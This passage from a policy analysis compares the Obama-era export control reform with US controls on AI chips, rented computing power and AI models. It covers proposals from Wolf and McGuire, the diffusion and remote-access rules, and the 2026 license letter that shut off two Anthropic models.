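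Extending AUKUS-style treatment to more allies is the proposal that descends most clearly from the reform. In Wolf's account, the Bush administration's defense trade treaties with Australia and Britain led to the reform, which in turn led to AUKUS. By May 2024, the United States had removed most of its dual-use controls on trade with the two countries, and in exchange they were making their own control systems comparable to the American one. Wolf would offer similar terms to other close allies if they adopted all the new joint controls and could enforce them. The US government would then treat exports from those countries much like exports from the United States.

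Wolf's plan would change the reform's terms by requiring allies to adopt new controls on China in exchange for easier trade. BIS did not ask this of the countries eligible for Strategic Trade Authorization (STA).

He also suggests smaller rewards. BIS could widen STA, on which it had already asked for public comment. It could also approve more "validated end users", vetted foreign companies that a Bush-era program allows to receive controlled goods without a license for each shipment. As a penalty, he suggests that BIS keep requiring licenses to export newly controlled items, even to close allies, until those allies adopt the same controls. The full list has 16 ideas, including lower tariffs, more visas and seats in the G7. Wolf admits that "most of these ideas are probably bad ideas for other reasons" and says he wants to start a discussion.

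Wolf wants a special envoy who reports to the White House and works only on these negotiations. The envoy would go from country to country to explain the security case, hear objections and work out matching rules, while Commerce and State kept their authority. The reform's joint briefings served a similar purpose, but officials gave them alongside their other duties. Wolf also wants allied defense ministries to take part, because trade ministries usually handle export controls abroad.

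Wolf's last major proposal is an office at Commerce to study whether controls work. It would check whether China can get a restricted item elsewhere, estimate what a control costs American industry, and report to Congress. In 2023 Wolf said BIS lacked the resources to properly evaluate "any of its controls", and a year later he changed "any" to "most". The proposal draws a lesson from a gap in the reform, whose officials could count licenses and shipments but had no good measure of whether security or trade had improved.

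None of this would work without adequate staff. Wolf said in 2024 that the export control staff was not much larger than during his tenure, despite a far bigger mission. At the November 2025 hearing, he urged Congress to provide BIS with more technical experts, Mandarin speakers and people with intelligence experience.

### An AI chip under rules like the 600 series

In a hypothetical example, which neither Wolf nor BIS has proposed, BIS writes an entry for AI chips modeled on the 600 series. The first paragraphs name chips above a certain computing speed. Paragraph .x covers parts specially designed for those chips, such as a cooling plate that fits only one controlled chip, but not an ordinary fan that also works in uncontrolled servers. An American company has orders from a cloud provider in Japan, a data center in Malaysia and an AI developer in China.

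| Buyer | 600 series rules, copied exactly | With Wolf's proposals added |
|---|---|---|
| Japanese cloud provider | License needed, because the final user is not a government | No license if Japan controls the same chips and the buyer accepts STA-style conditions |
| Malaysian data center | License needed, because Malaysia is not an STA country | License needed, unless Malaysia adopts the controls and the center becomes a validated end user |
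| Chinese AI developer | License needed; general policy of denial | The same, and Japan also refuses to sell comparable chips |

The Japanese sale shows where copying the reform unchanged would fail for AI chips. STA's restriction on final users suits fighter parts, which air forces buy, but private companies buy most AI chips. BIS would have to replace that restriction with something else, perhaps a duty to report who uses the chips and to admit inspectors.

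The de minimis rule would also work differently for AI chips. A small actuator accounts for far less than 25 percent of a training aircraft's value, which is the rule's limit, but AI chips can account for most of a server's value. A Japanese company that built servers with these chips would still need US permission to sell them to Malaysia, unless BIS made an exception for allies with matching controls.

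For a sale to a data center in Malaysia, BIS would need to know who owns the data center. If the owner had its headquarters in China, the October 2023 approach would treat the sale much like a sale to China, regardless of what the Malaysian government had agreed to.

The Chinese sale looks simplest, but BIS would need a different reason to refuse it. BIS presumes military use for 600 series parts, but it could not do so for a chip that also runs chatbots. It would have to argue that advanced computing in China is a threat in itself, and whether the government accepts that argument depends on the administration in office. The Trump administration approved sales to China of the H200, Nvidia's second most powerful AI chip, and witnesses at a House hearing in January 2026 called for it to reverse the decision, according to The Star's *Trump administration faces backlash over Nvidia H200 AI chip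 sales to China* (2026). Japan would have little reason to turn away Chinese customers whom Washington was willing to supply.

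## Where the comparison with AI is disputed

Few people besides Wolf have compared the reform with AI controls, so most objections come from a wider argument over whether the chip controls can work. In *Hard Then, Harder Now*, Lind and Mastanduno examine a different precedent, COCOM, which ran from 1949 to 1994 and grew to seventeen members. They conclude that lists of controlled goods keep growing, that the target country gets much of the technology anyway, and that the effort divides allies. They expect these problems to be harder to manage with China than they were with the Soviet Union.

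### Easing trade or slowing a rival

The reform made trade with allies easier, whereas the AI controls are meant to slow China, and it is hard to decide how much controls with that purpose should cover. COCOM's members wanted to restrict military technology and leave ordinary trade alone, but the Soviet military drew on the civilian economy, so the boundary between the two kept changing. In 1976 a Pentagon task force argued that even computers in commercial use should be controlled, because they gave the Soviets "cultural preparedness" for advanced technology.

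Lind and Mastanduno see the same growth today. Sullivan promised a "high fence" around a "small yard", nearly the phrase the Obama White House had used for the reform. The Biden administration then expanded the controls in October 2023 and again in December 2024, when it added 24 types of chipmaking equipment and the high-bandwidth memory that advanced AI systems need. A former Biden official described to them a daily fight against the Pentagon and other agencies to keep the yard small.

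A defender of the model could reply that the reform was never soft on China, and that its methods for writing a clear list work just as well for a strict one. The point about methods is true, but officials can't use them to decide how long the list should be. The reform's teams could ask whether a particular part gave the United States a military advantage. Sullivan's goal of "as large of a lead as possible" gives officials no similar test for when to stop adding items.

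Controls do not always expand, though. In April 2025 the Trump administration restricted sales of Nvidia's H20 chip and American chip-design software. By August it had allowed sales of both again, reportedly in exchange for looser Chinese controls on critical minerals. In January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption of denial with case-by-case review for some chips going to China. But the administration loosened the H20 restriction as part of a trade bargain, without reviewing the control list item by item.

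### What a list can name

Chips change much faster than an F-16 actuator, which does the same job for as long as the aircraft flies, and chipmakers can design their products to fall just below a legal threshold. After the Biden administration banned sales of Nvidia's A100 and H100 to China, Chinese companies stockpiled the slower A800 and H800 and ordered more than $5 billion of Nvidia chips for 2023 and 2024. BIS changed the thresholds in October 2023 to cover the A800 and H800, and Nvidia designed the H20 to comply with the new limits.

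The thresholds still had some effect. An AI expert quoted by Lind and Mastanduno estimated that a Chinese company might need 3,000 or more H800s to do the work of 1,000 H100s. The reform's drafters also knew that positive lists go out of date, so redesigned chips are a reason to revise the list often and quickly.

Rented computing power is a harder problem, because the chip never enters the customer's country. BIS had held since 2009 that its rules did not cover providing computing power over a network, as the law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A Chinese company could therefore rent chips in Malaysia that it could not buy. The House Select Committee on the CCP found that Chinese companies were using the cloud to get around the chip controls.

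The Bureau of Industry and Security closed part of this gap in November 2026 without declaring that renting is an export. Under its *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a company needs a license to ship advanced AI chips to any data center in the world if it knows that the center will provide large amounts of computing power to companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. If a data center takes on such customers later, its operator needs a license too. Online shops and social media companies can still rent chips for their recommendation systems.

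The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", BIS's measure of computing power. Roughly 760 H100s provide that much. The threshold applies to a single data center or to several that work as one. The rule also requires a license to ship advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where BIS sees a higher risk that buyers will pass them on. American-owned companies there are exempt if the exporter files reports.

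This is the best reply to the objection about rented chips, since an end-use control can cover a service that a list of goods cannot. But it depends on data center operators knowing who their customers are and who owns those customers. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) advises operators with several sites to consider separating the computing they sell to Chinese customers from the rest. The new threshold may therefore become another limit that companies design around, at least for work that a customer can split between unconnected sites.

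The November rule also has no de minimis level, so the control still applies when an American chip is built into a foreign-made server, even if the chip makes up little of the server's value. The law firm calls this a "see-through" provision, like the State Department rule that the reform replaced for many parts. The reform kept a zero limit for countries under an arms embargo, and BIS has now applied the same limit to those countries' companies wherever they rent.

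AI models that run on American servers fit the reform's categories worst. On June 12, 2026, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent the AI developer Anthropic an is-informed letter, which tells one company that a particular export now needs a license. The letter required a license before any foreign person anywhere, including Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States, could use its Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models. The company could not separate foreign users from American ones at short notice, so it switched both models off for everyone.

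According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the letter cited a section of ECRA that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security, and a regulation on items that might reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. The law firm thought the public record supported a finding of risk, but it knew of no precedent for using these provisions to require a license for every foreign person in the world.

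Commerce had never treated a model itself as controlled technology, or access to one as an export. Export control law defines technology as information needed to develop, produce or use another item, and the letter did not identify that item. Congress was also considering a bill to give BIS power over remote access, which suggests that BIS did not already have it. On June 23 an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order.

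With a positive list, other developers would at least have known whether their own models were controlled. But its drafters would first have to express the government's concern as an objective feature. Officials reportedly feared that users could bypass the models' safeguards and use them to find and exploit unknown software flaws. That risk depends on the safeguards and the user's skill as well as the model, so it is much harder to measure than horsepower.

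### A seven-year rewrite and a fast technology

Gregory Allen, an analyst whom Lind and Mastanduno quote, complained in 2024 that Chinese buyers and their suppliers never stop looking for loopholes, while the US government had shown it could manage "one update per year". The Obama-era reform moved more slowly than that. BIS proposed the framework for the 600 series in July 2011, and it took effect 27 months later.

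The comparison is slightly unfair to the reform, because writing a new list takes longer than amending one. The reform also created 0Y521, a temporary class for technologies not yet on any list. Three recent measures better show what a slower process would have gained and lost.

BIS published the diffusion rule on January 15, 2025, five days before President Biden left office. The rule sorted countries into three tiers. Eighteen close allies and partners could buy advanced chips with few limits, countries under an arms embargo remained cut off, and most others faced caps. The rule also controlled the weights (the numbers a model learns in training) of the most powerful closed models.

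BIS issued the rule as an interim final rule, which it can do before taking comments. Exporters had to comply with most of the rule from May 15, the day comments were due, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher export controls, new license exceptions aim to protect AI*. BIS would have had no time to act on the comments before then.

Industry and allied governments protested anyway. On May 13, two days before the deadline, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule and would replace it "in the future", as Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS to rescind rule on export controls for AI chips* reported. Eighteen months later, the November 2026 rule formally rescinded the earlier rule and removed the entry for model weights.

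In the meantime, exporters were unsure which older requirements still applied. Hogan Lovells' *BIS’s new enforcement guidance clarifies license requirement* describes one example, sales to Chinese-owned companies outside China. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had required a license for those sales since November 2023. On May 31, 2026, it confirmed in its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* that the requirement still applied.

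If BIS had used a process like the reform's, it would have published the tiers as a proposal, and officials would have briefed allies together. Countries facing caps could have objected before the rule took effect. But at the 600 series' pace, a rule proposed in January 2025 would not take effect until April 2027. To finish before Biden left office, BIS would have had to propose the tiers in October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

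Commerce sent its letter to Anthropic within about a day of Amazon's chief executive reportedly telling the Treasury secretary that Amazon researchers had bypassed the models' safeguards. On June 26, a second letter let certain "trusted partners" use Mythos 5. Public access to Fable 5 returned on June 30, after 18 days (Rasser 2026, *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*).

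Officials following the reform's methods would have written down which capabilities they wanted to control and applied the same test to every developer. Mayer Brown suggests that BIS could still do this through a 0Y521 entry. It is hard to estimate how long this would take, because BIS would first need technical criteria. A published entry also would not settle whether using a model remotely counts as an export.

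Rasser proposes a new agency that could review an emergency claim in 72 hours, order a temporary remedy and publish written findings within 30 days. The agency would need a new statute, so the proposal goes well beyond anything the reform did. The review could have spared customers around the world most of the 18-day shutdown if the danger was not acute, but even three days might have been too long if it was.

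The remote access rule is also an interim final rule. It took effect on November 19, 2026, and the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) is taking comments until January 19, 2027. *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (BIS, 2026) states that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote the rule and directed its release. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) quotes a Council on Foreign Relations fellow as saying they had never seen a BIS rule that BIS had not written.

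The reform's drafters would have worked out the rule among Commerce, State and Defense and published it as a proposal. With the same 60-day comment period, the rule could not have taken effect before late January 2027. At the pace of the 600 series, it would not have taken effect until February 2029, and Chinese developers could have kept renting chips until then.

The shorter delay seems acceptable. Data centers that already serve Chinese customers have 90 days to obtain a license anyway, and comments might have improved the threshold, which Morrison Foerster identifies as an issue for industry to raise. But the delay risks a rush of new contracts. When Washington announced its controls on chipmaking tools before its partners did, Chinese companies used the interval to stockpile machines.

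### Whether allies have to agree

Wolf argues that unilateral US controls lose their effect as foreign companies replace American parts. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, who helped write technology controls at the White House and the State Department, disagreed when he testified beside Wolf in November 2025. In *Protecting the Foundation*, McGuire (2025) argues that chipmaking tools are uniquely hard to copy. Five American, Dutch and Japanese companies hold 80 to 85 percent of the market, and the advanced Dutch and Japanese tools need components that only American firms make.

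The foreign direct product rule could let the United States control tools it does not make, but key allies are currently exempt. McGuire would suspend the exemptions until those allies fully match American controls. The allies leave servicing largely unrestricted and let their companies sell less advanced machines to China's most advanced chip plants and components to Chinese toolmakers. A House investigation found that Chinese companies had legally bought nearly $40 billion of advanced tools because of such inconsistencies, according to PYMNTS's *US Lawmakers Sound Alarm Over China’s Access to Advanced Chip Tools* (2025).

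McGuire argues that the advantage will last, citing the head of ASML, who thinks China needs 10 to 15 years to match the company's most advanced machines. But Wolf also worries about how fast ASML could replace its American suppliers if Washington used them against it, which that estimate does not address. The "ITAR-free" satellites show that foreign companies will design out American parts when they can find substitutes, but it is unclear how soon they could find them for chipmaking tools.

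Wolf accepts that unilateral controls can work in the short term, so part of his disagreement with McGuire is about how long the controls need to work. Someone who expects the next few years of AI to be decisive has good reason to side with McGuire. Their remedies are also similar in that both would restrict allies' trade. Wolf has suggested keeping license requirements on what allies buy from the United States until they adopt the same controls, while McGuire would restrict what allies sell to China.

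COCOM's history is a warning for both. Its members had a common enemy nearby and did at most 10 percent of their trade with the Soviet bloc, but allies still cheated. Japan's Toshiba and a Norwegian company sold the Soviet Union milling machines that made its submarines quieter, and Toshiba agreed to the sale only after learning that French companies were selling similar equipment. When the United States tried to force compliance by punishing foreign companies, it caused political crises in its alliances.

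Today China is the largest trading partner of Germany, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan, and Washington negotiates with each government separately. This makes the pressure McGuire proposes riskier and Wolf's proposed new regime harder to build. The reform is little help as a precedent because it mostly offered allies easier trade and did not ask them to give up a major customer.

Lind and Mastanduno are less convincing when they suggest that the controls may be making China stronger. They point to DeepSeek, a Chinese company that built a leading model in January 2025 with fewer and weaker chips than its American rivals, but no one knows what it would have built with more and better chips. The House Select Committee on the CCP, which wants tighter controls, found that China's weakness in chipmaking tools had left it with worse chips and lagging models, and dependent on foreign cloud services.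 COCOM's record is also mixed. The leading study of Soviet technology imports concluded that the embargo "probably" slowed Soviet military progress.

### Who would do the work

Gates wanted to free officials from easy cases so they could focus on hard ones, but the AI controls mostly add cases. Under the November 2026 rule, BIS has to decide on licenses for five more countries, judge data centers one by one, and handle reports from exporters to American-owned companies. It also plans to watch for governments that tolerate evasion. A study cited by Lind and Mastanduno found that Chinese and Russian buyers can set up a shell company within days, while exposing one may take years. Medill on the Hill reported that witnesses at the November 2025 hearing listed staff shortages at BIS among the reasons that chips get past the controls.

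The reform suggests one answer: stop requiring licenses for sales that carry little risk. The exemptions for American-owned companies and recommendation systems already cover some of these sales, and BIS could extend similar terms to vetted cloud companies in allied countries. But the reform increased BIS's workload, and the reform could draw on experts from the military services who knew the aircraft and ships under review.

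The nearest equivalent for AI models is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a Commerce Department body that tests advanced models. It has completed more than 40 evaluations, but Rasser puts its staff at roughly 30 and its total funding since 2024 at about $30 million. One think tank estimates that a properly equipped center would cost about $84 million a year.
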